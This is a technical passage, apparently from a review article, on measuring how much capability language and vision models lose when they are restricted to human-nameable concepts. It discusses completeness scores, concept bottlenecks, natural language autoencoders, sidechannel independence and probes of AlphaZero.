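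Paulo and Belrose compared the resulting loss with the losses of earlier checkpoints of Pythia, saved during its training. With the transcoder alone, the model matched a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With all the transcoder's features predicted from descriptions, it matched a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15%. Predicting the features from descriptions therefore cut the equivalent training data by a further factor of about 1.7 to 2.5. These estimates are rough because the checkpoints' losses on this sample did not fall steadily during training. Paulo and Belrose got similar results with an autoencoder for the residual stream, although it started lower, at about 10% before any descriptions were used.

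Setting the MLP's output to zero did about as much harm as running it on the English descriptions, so the descriptions preserved almost nothing of what this MLP contributes. A predictor that ignored them and predicted that every feature was inactive would have done only slightly worse.

False alarms caused most of the trouble. Only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active on any token, so a predictor that was right about 99% of the inactive ones would still wrongly activate more than 300. The actual predictor was right about around 80% of them, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose reduced these with quantile normalization, which rescales each feature's predictions so that they are zero, small or large as often as the true values are. This removed many false alarms but also set many correct predictions to zero. Without the normalization, the rewritten model was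 about as bad as a model with hardly any training.

This problem gets worse as the dictionary grows, whether or not the concepts are hard to name. At the same 80% rate, 16 million features would produce more than 3 million false alarms per token. A larger model that needs a larger dictionary therefore also needs more precise descriptions, or a method that does not test every description against every token.

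The loss in this experiment also reflects the procedure as much as the concepts. Each description was a single sentence written from examples where a feature was active, so it did not have to rule out similar cases where the feature was inactive. The normalization relied on a limited sample of predictions, because 10,000 passages already took 327 million calls to Llama. When Paulo and Belrose normalized with the true distribution of feature values instead, the rewritten model did better than deletion. However, their transcoder included a linear path from input to output that bypasses the features. The figures may therefore give the descriptions some credit for information that passed through this residual channel.

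### Descriptions without a dictionary

Natural language autoencoders use free-form English descriptions instead of a dictionary. One network, the verbalizer, writes a description of a representation, and a second, the reconstructor, predicts the original representation from that description. Researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses representations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and trains the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with the negative reconstruction error as its reward.

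The method is attractive for measuring how much capability a model loses when restricted to human language, because only words pass between the two networks. It doesn't require naming features separately or deciding which of thousands of descriptions apply. Substituting the reconstruction into the model would give a single excess loss for the whole translation into English and back.

Natural language autoencoders are usually scored by the fraction of variance explained, which is the proportion of the variation between representations that their reconstructions capture (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). Like reconstruction error for sparse autoencoders, this score is an imperfect guide to how much substitution harms the model. Some of these autoencoders also discard the length of the vector. The training reward in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural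 Language Autoencoders* (2026) depends only on the angle between the original and the reconstruction, so a substitution test would have to get the length from another source.

The descriptions seem to contain useful information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests Qwen3-8B on judging a blogger's age group, the period of an old book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of four to eight of its own representations than with the text itself. This fits the idea of usable information from the second section, but the tests don't measure how much the descriptions left out.

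The descriptions may also leak information, as concept bottlenecks can. Training rewards a description when the reconstructor can recover the vector from it, whether or not a person would understand the description the same way. The two networks could therefore come to encode information in word choices that look incidental to a person. A low excess loss would then overstate how much of the representation people can express in words. One could check for this by paraphrasing the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor and measuring how much the loss rises.

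*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a system trained on one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little drop in variance explained. Model generations differ far more than that, so developers would probably have to train a new system for each one. They could compare the loss from putting representations into English across generations only if they trained each system with similar care.

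## Completeness scores for a set of concepts

Researchers who substitute explanations into language models report the damage as a rise in loss, but accuracy is a more natural unit for classifiers. A completeness score is the share of a classifier's accuracy that a set of concepts can rebuild. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) defined the score for trained models in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Other researchers have since used "completeness" for different ratios, which can give different results for the same model.

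### Computing the score

The method splits a trained classifier f at some layer into two parts, Φ and h, so that f(x) = h(Φ(x)). Φ turns the input into a representation, and h turns that representation into an answer. Many networks compute a separate vector for each part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a short run of words. In VGG-16, an image classifier, one layer holds 49 vectors of 512 numbers, each computed from a different square of the photograph.

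A concept is a direction in the space of these vectors, represented by a vector of length one. The dot product of a part's vector and the concept vector is large when the two point the same way. Yeh and colleagues set every product below a threshold to zero, because a low value means only that the part does not show the concept. They then rescale each part's vector of products to a common length and join these vectors into one list of concept scores, v(x).

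The second half of the network cannot run on v(x), which has the wrong size. They therefore train a map g that turns v(x) back into something the shape of Φ(x), and run h, unchanged, on the result. The completeness score is

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

where A_model is the classifier's accuracy on validation data, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy that h(g(v(x))) reaches with any choice of g. If a yes-or-no classifier is right 90% of the time, and the version that runs on concept scores is right 80% of the time, then η = (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75.

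One could also discard h and train a new classifier on the concept scores. Yeh and colleagues keep h because the score then depends on the model they want to explain, and because training g alone takes less compute.

### The exclusive-or example

Suppose an input consists of m independent concepts, each present with probability one half, and the model outputs their exclusive-or, which is 1 when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can predict the output with only 50% accuracy, the same as chance, because the missing concept flips the output half the time. Those m − 1 concepts therefore have a completeness score of 0. Adding the last concept raises the accuracy to 100% and the score to 1.

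A researcher could therefore identify nine of ten concepts correctly and see no improvement in the score. The nine concepts also have zero mutual information with the output, so the problem is not specific to accuracy. Yeh and colleagues use this example to criticize methods that rate each concept by how much a small step along its direction changes the output. Such methods can miss concepts that matter only in combination, and a list of highly rated concepts may still not be enough to predict the output.

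ConceptSHAP divides the credit among concepts using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. A concept's score is the rise in completeness when it joins the set, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added. In the exclusive-or example, only the last concept to join raises completeness. Each of the m concepts is last in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit.

### Experiments with the score

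Yeh and colleagues used the score to search for concepts as well as evaluate them. Their method adjusts the concept vectors and g together so that the rebuilt model predicts the labels well. An extra term in the training objective keeps the concepts distinct from one another and close to the patches or phrases that illustrate them.

They first tested the method on artificial images made from 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. The classifier was 99.9% accurate. Twenty people looked at the image patches closest to each discovered concept and chose the shape the patches shared. With five concepts from the new method, they identified all five relevant shapes, compared with averages of 2.75 to 3.9 for other methods.

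For a classifier that was 90% accurate on photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the method found 70 concepts, of which 53 remained after near-duplicates were removed. One was a grass texture that mattered for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Ten people then tried to pick which of three image patches belonged with a concept's examples. They were right 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for a simple clustering method and 27% for principal component analysis, which was below the 33% expected from guessing.

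The discovered concepts also had higher completeness scores than the concepts from every other method on both sets of images. This is weak evidence for the method, because it was the only one that trained its concepts to maximize the score.

The last experiment used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts, each scored on runs of ten words, reached a completeness of 0.97. With chance at 50%, this means the model rebuilt from these concepts was about 88.8% accurate, roughly one percentage point below the original. Two of the concepts matched phrases of criticism, and the other two mostly matched praise or remarks on the plot. Yeh and colleagues then tested the effect of adding text to the end of each review. Phrases typical of the bluntest critical concept lowered the average score for positive sentiment from 0.516 to 0.103, phrases typical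 of the most admiring concept raised it to 0.678, and random sentences barely changed it (0.498).

The four ConceptSHAP values for the film reviews were 0.306, 0.280, 0.174 and 0.141. By definition, they should add up to the full set's score of 0.97 minus the empty set's score, but they add up to 0.90. Either the empty set scored 0.07 instead of 0, or one of the published figures is slightly wrong. More importantly, a few concepts can easily cover the task of telling praise from criticism, so 0.97 should not be taken as typical.

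### What the score can hide

The definition uses the best possible map g, but in practice researchers have to choose a kind of map and train it. Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units. Suppose the output is the exclusive-or of two concepts, v(x) contains both, and the rest of the model is a single weighted sum. If g is also a weighted sum, it can get at most three of the four cases right, for a score of 0.5. If g is a small neural network, the score is 1, even though the concepts are the same. The choice of g plays the same role as the choice of predictors in the definition of usable information.

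A very powerful g causes the opposite problem. It could compute the answer from the concept scores itself, then output whatever representation makes h give that answer. The score would be high even if the original model computed its answer in a different way.

The number of concepts can also understate how much information reaches g. Ten concepts in the VGG-16 layer produce 490 scores, one for each concept in each of the 49 squares, and these scores are not rounded to yes or no. They can therefore carry leaked information, which the completeness score does not separate from what the concept names imply.

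Because the score uses accuracy, it does not reflect confidence. If the original model gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the rebuilt model gives it 51%, both are right and the completeness is 1, but the loss has risen from 0.01 to 0.67 nats. The score also compares predictions with the true labels, not with the original model's predictions, so it can be 1 even if two models that are each 90% accurate disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. The score can exceed 1 if g corrects some of the model's mistakes.

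Accuracy also understates the value of partial information when there are many possible answers. In the playing-card example, the concept "red" supplies half the information but raises accuracy only from 25% to 50%, so its completeness is (50 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 1/3. With N equally likely answers, a concept that halves the options scores 1/(N − 1), which falls much faster as N grows than the share of information the concept supplies.

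| Equally likely answers | Completeness of one halving concept | Share of the information it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 6.7% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 10% |

With 1,024 answers and ten such concepts, nine of them supply 90% of the information but have a completeness of only about 50%. A researcher who adds concepts one by one would see the score barely change at first and then rise steeply near the end. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a completeness score based on its top prediction would probably behave similarly.

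Finally, the score does not depend on whether anyone can name the concepts. Like the bottlenecks built on random strings in the first section, meaningless directions can do well. If there are as many directions as the representation has dimensions, and no threshold removes any of the products, g can recover the representation exactly from almost any random choice of directions, which gives a score of 1. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that discovered concepts can score highly without making sense to people, and suggest that the network may then rely on something hard to explain. They address this with the extra training term and the tests with people, but neither is part of the score. Unless somebody has checked the names separately, a completeness score therefore does not show how much capability a restriction to human concepts would remove.

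### An information-based score for models with a residual channel

A residual channel raises a different difficulty. The model has both concept scores c and an unnamed vector z, and its accuracy depends on both. According to Debot and Marra, Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a completeness score for this case in 2022, in a paper on leakage. It replaces accuracy with mutual information:

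τ = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

The completeness score τ is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts supply. For the card suits and the concept "red", τ is 1/2. The available information equals I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C), so 1 − τ is the missing information from the second section as a share of the total.

The two quantities are hard to compute directly, so researchers estimate them from losses. They train an extra network q to guess the content of the residual channel from the concepts alone, and run the model twice, once with the guess and once with the real content:

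τ ≈ (H(Y) − L_guessed) / (H(Y) − L_real)

Suppose the answer has an entropy H(Y) of 2 bits, the model's loss is 0.2 bits, and the loss with the guessed channel is 1.1 bits. Then τ is (2 − 1.1)/(2 − 0.2), or 0.5. The estimate has the same form as loss recovered, but its baseline is a predictor that uses only how common each answer is, instead of the damaged model. It has a similar weakness, because a considerable excess loss barely lowers the score when H(Y) is several nats above the loss of a good model, as it is for language.

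The estimate can also be badly wrong when the model does not use its channel. The two losses are then identical, so τ is 1 however little the concepts contain. A strict bottleneck would always score 1 for the same reason. The exact ratio avoids this problem because its denominator depends on the input itself, not on how a particular model uses it.

Debot and Marra also object that the score measures how much information the channel encodes beyond the concepts, not how much the model uses the channel. In the extreme case from the first section, the final layer ignores the concept scores and uses only the channel. If the concepts also contain everything relevant to the task, the extra network can predict the channel's content from them, and τ is 1. Yet someone who inspects the final layer's weights learns nothing about how "gray hair" or "beard" affects the answer.

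The objection holds for interpretability but matters less for measuring capability. In the example, the concepts are sufficient, so someone could build an equally accurate model without the channel if the layers after the concepts were flexible enough. An accurate value of τ would show that restricting a model to the vocabulary need not reduce accuracy, but it would not reveal that this particular model bypasses its vocabulary, which a developer also needs to know to check whether a restriction is in force.

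### The Sidechannel Independence Score

The test from the first section, which switches the channel off and counts the predictions that stay the same, measures use directly. Debot and Marra call the result the Sidechannel Independence Score. If y(x) is the model's normal prediction and ȳ(x) its prediction with the channel off, then

SIS = share of inputs x with y(x) = ȳ(x)

A model that ignores its channel scores 100%. By default, the fixed content comes from averaging over the training data. If the channel is a vector, the fixed content is in practice the average vector. The model can instead learn a fixed vector during training.

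The score also limits how much accuracy can depend on the channel. If SIS is 95%, switching off the channel changes only 5% of the predictions, so accuracy can change by at most five percentage points. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a large change in accuracy, because the new predictions may be as accurate as the ones they replace.

Researchers estimate the score on a finite test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from n inputs is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for an estimate of 60% on 1,000 inputs, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%. The narrower interval would require about 4,600 inputs.

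A model that answers "yes" for 80% of photographs, and always answers "yes" with the channel off, scores 80% even though its concepts contribute nothing. The average channel vector may also be unlike any vector the model received in training, so some of the changed predictions could be due to the unusual input rather than the missing information. Zero ablation has the same problem.

In one set of experiments, the models had to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was male, young or attractive. The concepts were other attributes, such as blond hair, and were not sufficient for the prediction. In another, the models had to predict the sum of two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits themselves, which were sufficient. Debot and Marra tested five designs with a residual channel and rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage. When trained only for accuracy, the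 models had low independence scores, even on the digits, where flexible designs could have predicted the sum without the channel.

They then penalized the model during training for any difference between its output probabilities with the channel on and off. On the photographs, the most accurate model with a linear final layer reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In the penalized model, the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to named attributes such as gray hair, instead of unnamed channel numbers. Other ways of encouraging a model to use its concepts, such as randomly switching off the channel during training, raised independence less.

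The loss of 0.19 percentage points is small, but it comes from relying less on the channel rather than from a strict bottleneck, since accuracy was measured with the channel switched on. The comparison of independence scores is also slightly uneven. When the channel was switched off, the penalized models used a learned vector in its place, which can make a model more capable without its channel, while the other models used an average.

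For the digits, models with linear final layers were either very accurate and fully dependent on the channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Each possible sum had its own yes-or-no output, and no weighted sum of the digit concepts can separate a sum of 7 from both smaller and larger sums. The channel supplied extra computation, not extra information. Debot and Marra illustrate this with the exclusive-or of two concepts. The channel can hold "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and the final layer then only has to add them. For the digits, an exact completeness score would be 1 while the independence score was low, so the vocabulary is adequate and the dependence comes from the limits of the final layer. Another design, given logical rules taken from decision trees, reached nearly perfect accuracy on the digits with almost no dependence on the channel.

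### Bounding incompleteness by reconstruction error

Computing a completeness score requires training an extra map or network, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction error is available as soon as the autoencoder is trained. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small reconstruction error guarantees that little is missing from the set of concepts.

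They treat any method for finding concepts in a trained model as an autoencoder, with an encoder E that produces concept scores and a decoder D that rebuilds the representation. Keeping the notation f(x) = h(Φ(x)), they define three errors, each a root mean square over the same distribution of inputs:

- Reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between Φ(x) and D(E(Φ(x))).
- Fidelity error, FE, is the distance between the model's output and the output of h when it runs on the reconstruction.
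- Model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest distance from the model's output that any function of the concept scores can achieve.

The theorem is

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

and the proof takes two steps. Decoding the concept scores and then running h is one possible function of those scores, so the best function does at least as well, which gives MCE ≤ FE. The other inequality needs an assumption, that h is Lipschitz with constant L. This means that moving the representation by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Applying this to every input and averaging gives FE ≤ L · RE.

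The result holds however the autoencoder was trained, as long as the errors are finite. If the reconstruction is exact, the concepts are complete even without the Lipschitz assumption. The assumption holds for networks built from weighted sums and simple activation functions. However, L for many layers is usually found by multiplying the layers' constants, which can give a larger value than necessary. For an autoencoder halfway through a large language model, the bound would probably be too loose to use.

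Kůr and colleagues tested how loose the bound is where L is known exactly. They split ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, at two points near the end and fitted five kinds of autoencoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at the earlier split. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the final layer hardly responds to, whereas L is set by the direction it responds to most. At the earlier split, errors in different parts of the image also partly canceled.

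The inequality between MCE and FE seemed much tighter. When Kůr and colleagues trained better functions to predict the model's output from the concept scores, the error was at most about 9% lower than from decoding the scores and running h. They could not compute the true minimum, so a better function may exist. The autoencoders were far from complete. For the four kinds with linear decoders, the score for the predicted category was typically off by about 6, which could change the odds of that category by a factor of about 400.

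This approach avoids several weaknesses of Yeh and colleagues' score. It compares the rebuilt outputs with the model's own outputs rather than the labels, and it uses the full numerical output, so changes in confidence count. It also bounds the excess loss when a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss then changes by at most √2 times the distance the outputs move, so the average excess loss is at most √2 · L · RE nats.

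The bound guarantees near-completeness when the reconstruction error is small, but concepts with a large error may also be nearly complete, because the part of the representation they miss may not affect the output. Kůr and colleagues also stress that their guarantees do not show that people can understand the concepts.

They also use "completeness" to mean that the contributions assigned to separate concepts add up to the model's output, which is easy to confuse with the word's other meanings. With linear decoders and a linear final layer, the contributions added up exactly to the rebuilt model's output, so their only error was the fidelity error. The contributions can therefore add up exactly even when the concepts miss much of what the original model does.

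### Keeping only the top few concepts

A model may draw on thousands of concepts, more than a person can read for a single prediction. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan et al., 2026) tested whether a few are enough. Its model builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. One added layer scores each image on named concepts, and another scores each possible answer on the same concepts. To rate an answer, the model multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up the five largest products.

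For each of 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, they ranked the concepts by contribution, kept only the top few, and classified the image again. They also tried removing the top few and keeping the rest. As a control, they kept or removed the same number of concepts chosen at random from those that contributed positively. The vocabulary had 4,751 concepts, and the intact model's accuracy was 81.74%.

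| Accuracy after the change | 1 concept | 2 concepts | 3 concepts | 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top ones | 47.44% | 70.73% | 79.16% | 81.72% |
| Keep only random ones | 18.34% | 36.15% | 54.91% | 76.42% |
| Remove the top ones | 59.91% | 31.62% | 12.87% | 3.86% |
| Remove random ones | 74.51% | 62.48% | 47.80% | 22.08% |

Using only three concepts lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Completeness is therefore 0.97 by the formula of Yeh and colleagues, with the intact concept model as the baseline. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 72.59% with the top three concepts and 76.46% with the intact model.

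The figures for five concepts are close to guaranteed, because the model adds up only five products for each answer. The result for three is more informative, but the test measures only overall accuracy, so newly correct predictions could offset newly wrong ones. If the ranking uses contributions to the winning answer, as it seems to, the test also removes evidence for the other answers, which makes the original prediction easier to preserve.

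The top three concepts also differ from image to image. Choosing three of 4,751 concepts can convey up to 34 bits, while naming one of 1,000 equally likely categories takes only 10 bits. The result therefore shows that individual predictions have short explanations, but not that a small vocabulary is enough. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues cut the finished model's vocabulary to the same 500 concepts for every image, and accuracy fell to 63.93%.

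They also trained new models on the reduced vocabularies. Restricting the finished model to 100 of the 370 bird concepts gave 18.76%, while training a new model on the same 100 gave 48.08%. On ImageNet with 2,000 concepts, the restricted model did slightly better than the newly trained one, at 81.75% against 80.38%. A completeness score for a finished model can therefore greatly understate how well a model could do if it were trained on the same small vocabulary.

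These percentages assume that each concept score measures the concept it is named after. Shi and colleagues checked 60 of the bird concepts by showing GPT-4o, a commercial AI model, the images that scored highest on each. It rated the images as matching the concept's name in 67% of cases, compared with 31% for randomly chosen images.

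## Accuracy and playing strength as measures of the cost

The simplest way to measure the capability lost by restricting a model to human concepts is to give the same test to a restricted and an unrestricted model and subtract the scores. This requires only two accuracies, whereas a completeness score requires an extra map from concepts back to the representation. The difference is also in a unit that matters to users, such as the share of birds misidentified.

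### Accuracy gaps from 2020 to 2026

Models that predict named attributes first and then the answer existed before the term "concept bottleneck". Koh and colleagues mention examples from 2009 for recognizing faces and identifying animals. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than these models, which gave the impression that interpretability reduces accuracy. In the bird experiment of 2020, the loss seemed small, at 2.4 percentage points.

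Koh and colleagues also checked whether the shape of the network explained the gap. Their standard network had a layer of 112 numbers, like the bottleneck, but these were not tied to the attributes. Removing that layer lowered the error only from 17.5% to 17.3%. The narrow layer therefore added almost no error, and the 2.4-point gap came from tying its numbers to the attributes.

The gap changed with the amount of training data. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the images matched the standard network trained on all of them. On the birds, the joint bottleneck was slightly ahead when there were few photographs and behind when there were many. Koh and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified case in which the concepts are noisy weighted sums of d input numbers, and the answer is a noisy weighted sum of k concepts. If a model's excess error is its squared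 error above the lowest possible, then for large training sets

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and a σ_C² one tenth of σ_Y², the bottleneck's excess error is at most a tenth of the standard model's. But this case assumes that the concepts are sufficient. Both excess errors also shrink toward zero as the data grow, so the bottleneck only learns faster.

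The choice of test photographs can reverse the gap. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the bottlenecks between 48.2% and 49.6%, because the standard network had relied more on the background. The restriction appears to improve capability by about 14 points on this test, though the standard network is still more accurate on ordinary photographs.

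A comparison from June 2026 covers more kinds of images. Shi and colleagues compared their concept model with CLIP, the image-text network it builds on, in two settings. In the first, a language model wrote a vocabulary for each of seven sets of images, and they trained the concept layers on that set. The unrestricted baseline was a linear probe on CLIP's output. In the second, they trained the concept layers once, on captioned images from the web, with a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts. They then tested the model on all seven sets without further training, against CLIP used the same way.

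| Images | Tailored vocabulary: concept model / CLIP | Gap | General vocabulary: concept model / CLIP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 97.5% / 98.0% | 0.5 | 95.3% / 96.2% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 84.1% / 87.5% | 3.4 | 75.7% / 77.9% | 2.2 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 81.9% / 83.9% | 2.0 | 66.1% / 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Food | 93.4% / 95.2% | 1.8 | 84.3% / 92.9% | 8.6 |
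| Pet breeds | 91.2% / 95.1% | 3.9 | 76.6% / 93.5% | 16.9 |
| Textures | 75.6% / 82.1% | 6.5 | 50.2% / 55.3% | 5.1 |
| Birds | 75.0% / 84.5% | 9.5 | 36.3% / 62.3% | 26.0 |
| Average | | 3.9 | | 9.8 |

The gap for birds is 9.5 points with the 370 concepts written for them and 26 points with the general vocabulary, which is about 40 times as long. Shi and colleagues suggest that the general list may lack the attributes that separate one species from another. Pet breeds, which also differ in small details, show the second-largest gap. Missing attributes cannot be the whole explanation, since the general vocabulary had the smaller gap of the two vocabularies on textures and CIFAR-100.

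The gap also depends on the task, even for a single model. With the general vocabulary, the concept model was on average 2.5 points behind CLIP at finding the right image for a caption and 9.2 points behind at finding the right caption for an image.

The 9.5-point gap for birds in 2026 is much larger than the 2.4 points that Koh and colleagues found with the same photographs. The increase reflects different methods rather than a decline in concept models. Koh and colleagues used attributes labeled by people and trained the whole network. Shi and colleagues used concepts written by a language model and labeled by an object detector, kept CLIP unchanged, and allowed only five concepts to count toward each answer.

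A restricted model's accuracy depends as much on its design as on the restriction. Shi and colleagues compared five designs that all build on the same smaller version of CLIP and use about five concepts per answer. The designs' average accuracy on four sets of images ranged from 18.9% to 71.1%. Much of any measured accuracy gap may therefore come from a poor design. Apart from leakage, a gap measured with one design is an upper estimate of the accuracy loss that the restriction makes unavoidable.

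### Known and unknown concepts

The accuracy formula that Parisini and colleagues derived in *Concept frustration* (March 2026) shows how accuracy depends on coverage in a simplified case. A task has a yes-or-no answer, which is yes when a hidden score is above zero. The score is a weighted sum of known concepts, which are on the model's list, and unknown concepts, which are not, plus random noise. All of them follow bell curves. The best accuracy that any model could reach from the known concepts alone is

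accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(√(S/N))

where S is the variance in the score that the known concepts can predict and N is the variance that they cannot. These break down further into

S = T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃
N = T₄ + noise

T₁ is the signal in the known concepts. T₃ is the part of the unknown concepts' signal that the known concepts can predict, because the two are correlated. T₂ is positive if this predictable part shifts the answer in the same direction as the known concepts do, and negative if it shifts the answer the opposite way. T₄ is the rest of the unknown concepts' signal, which the known concepts cannot predict.

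For example, suppose the known concepts contribute 50 units of variance, the unknown ones 40 and the noise 10, with no correlation between known and unknown. Then S equals N, and the best accuracy is 75%. A model that used all the concepts would have 90 units of signal against 10 of noise and reach 90%, so using only the known concepts lowers accuracy by 15 points. If the known concepts could also predict half of the variance from the unknown ones, with T₂ still at zero, accuracy would be 82% and the gap would fall to 8 points. To reach 99% accuracy, the known concepts have to predict 99.9% of the variance in the score.

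Parisini and colleagues then trained models on 600 artificial datasets with 50 concepts, of which 10 to 40 were known. Unrestricted models reached about 94% accuracy. Bottleneck models reached 78% when the known and unknown concepts were independent, 72% when their correlations fitted the relationships among the known concepts, and 70% when their correlations contradicted those relationships.

The fall from 78% to 72% is surprising. The formula implies that correlation should usually help, since T₃ is never negative and T₂ was close to zero on average. But the trained bottlenecks predicted their known concepts far less accurately when there were correlations, with an average squared error of 41 instead of 2. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from models that failed to learn their known concepts, which is a problem with training rather than coverage.

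They also tested the effect of adding a missing concept. To detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, one bottleneck used scores for positive and negative sentiment, and another also used the intensity of the sentiment. Average accuracy was 72.8% with two concepts and 80.5% with three. For telling gulls from terns in 887 photographs, adding "solid wing pattern" to "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 75.5%. Accuracy varied so much between the ten splits of the data that neither of these large differences was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.058 and 0.097).

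This kind of comparison doesn't need an unrestricted model, and it measures the value of a single concept in points of accuracy. But that value depends on which concepts are already on the list. In the exclusive-or example, adding a concept can leave accuracy unchanged until the last one is added.

### Small rises in loss and lost skills

A language model can lose a skill with little change in its average loss on text, because the average counts every token equally and some skills matter at only a few tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a difficult step in a proof, and the unrestricted model gives the correct token a probability of 90% while the restricted model gives it 1%. The surprisal at that token rises by ln 90, or 4.5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.00045 nats. Substituting an autoencoder into GPT-2 raised the loss by 0.081 nats, about 180 times as much, so a study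 that measured only loss would probably miss the disappearance of the skill.

Tasks with many steps also magnify the effect of small increases in loss. A model that must get 50 steps right completes the task 61% of the time if it succeeds at each step with 99% probability, but only 22% of the time if that probability falls to 97%. The excess loss is only about 0.02 nats per step.

Some interpretability researchers have argued in online discussions that preserving 80% of a model's score on a hard task is much more difficult, and more meaningful, than recovering 80% of its loss on web text. If GPT-3.5 solves half as many programming problems as GPT-4, then an explanation that keeps 80% of GPT-4's score must capture something that GPT-3.5 lacks. Recovering 80% of the loss does not show this, because a far weaker model could do that when the baseline is zero ablation.

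The main counter-argument is that a task can also be easier to explain than text in general. Web text draws on everything people write about, while a single task may need few concepts. Four were almost enough to classify film reviews, for example. If people do the task as well as the model, they may already have names for all the concepts it needs. Some researchers add that a new capability might appear suddenly from one model generation to the next. A restricted version of the newer model could then have a high loss on text and still be better than the older model at tasks that need this capability. Others in the same discussion doubt that this effect is large.

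Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different tasks. A model restricted to human concepts would lose little performance at classifying film reviews, but would probably lose a lot on a task at the limit of what models can do. A developer worried about giving up the most advanced capabilities should therefore test those directly and treat the average loss in performance as weak evidence.

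Task scores are noisier than loss, however, because a test may have only 50 or 100 hard problems, while a sample of text can include millions of tokens. If two models each solve about half of 100 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points when the results are independent. Giving both models the same problems usually reduces the noise, but a gap of two or three points would still be hard to detect.

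### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Tests with answers written by people are a poor way to measure knowledge that people lack. Games avoid this problem because the rules decide who wins. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64. If a concept-restricted chess program played an unrestricted one, the difference in rating would be a measure of lost capability that does not rely on anyone's opinion of either program's moves.

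DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in this network. They used 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops, along with the components of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions. They trained linear probes on 100,000 positions from human games to predict each concept from each of the network's layers, and repeated this at many points during AlphaZero's training.

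The probes could at least partly reconstruct many of the concepts. For many concepts, their accuracy was low until the network had trained for about 32,000 steps, and then it rose quickly. Accuracy also rose over about the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then stayed level. The later layers may be computing which move to play, or something that the list of concepts does not include.

Two of the Stockfish concepts became harder to find in AlphaZero's network as it got stronger. The probes' predictions of Stockfish's score for threats improved at first and later got worse. Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces on the board, became less predictable from the later layers after about 100,000 of the million training steps. This fits the idea that stronger systems move away from human concepts, but AlphaZero may have replaced a crude formula for threats with a better one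 that people would also recognize.

Some of the probes' errors support that reading. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe's prediction was too favorable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands, while the network's activations apparently reflected the coming capture. A low score for a probe can therefore mean that the concept being probed is a poor version of what people know.

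Measuring the cost requires predicting the network's output from human concepts, whereas these probes predict human concepts from the network. AlphaZero could represent all 116 concepts perfectly and still owe most of its strength to other concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, takes a step towards measuring the cost by predicting AlphaZero's value for a position from sets of human concepts. It also tracks the weights of those concepts during training. Material dominates early, and subtler concepts such as king safety and piece mobility become important only later.

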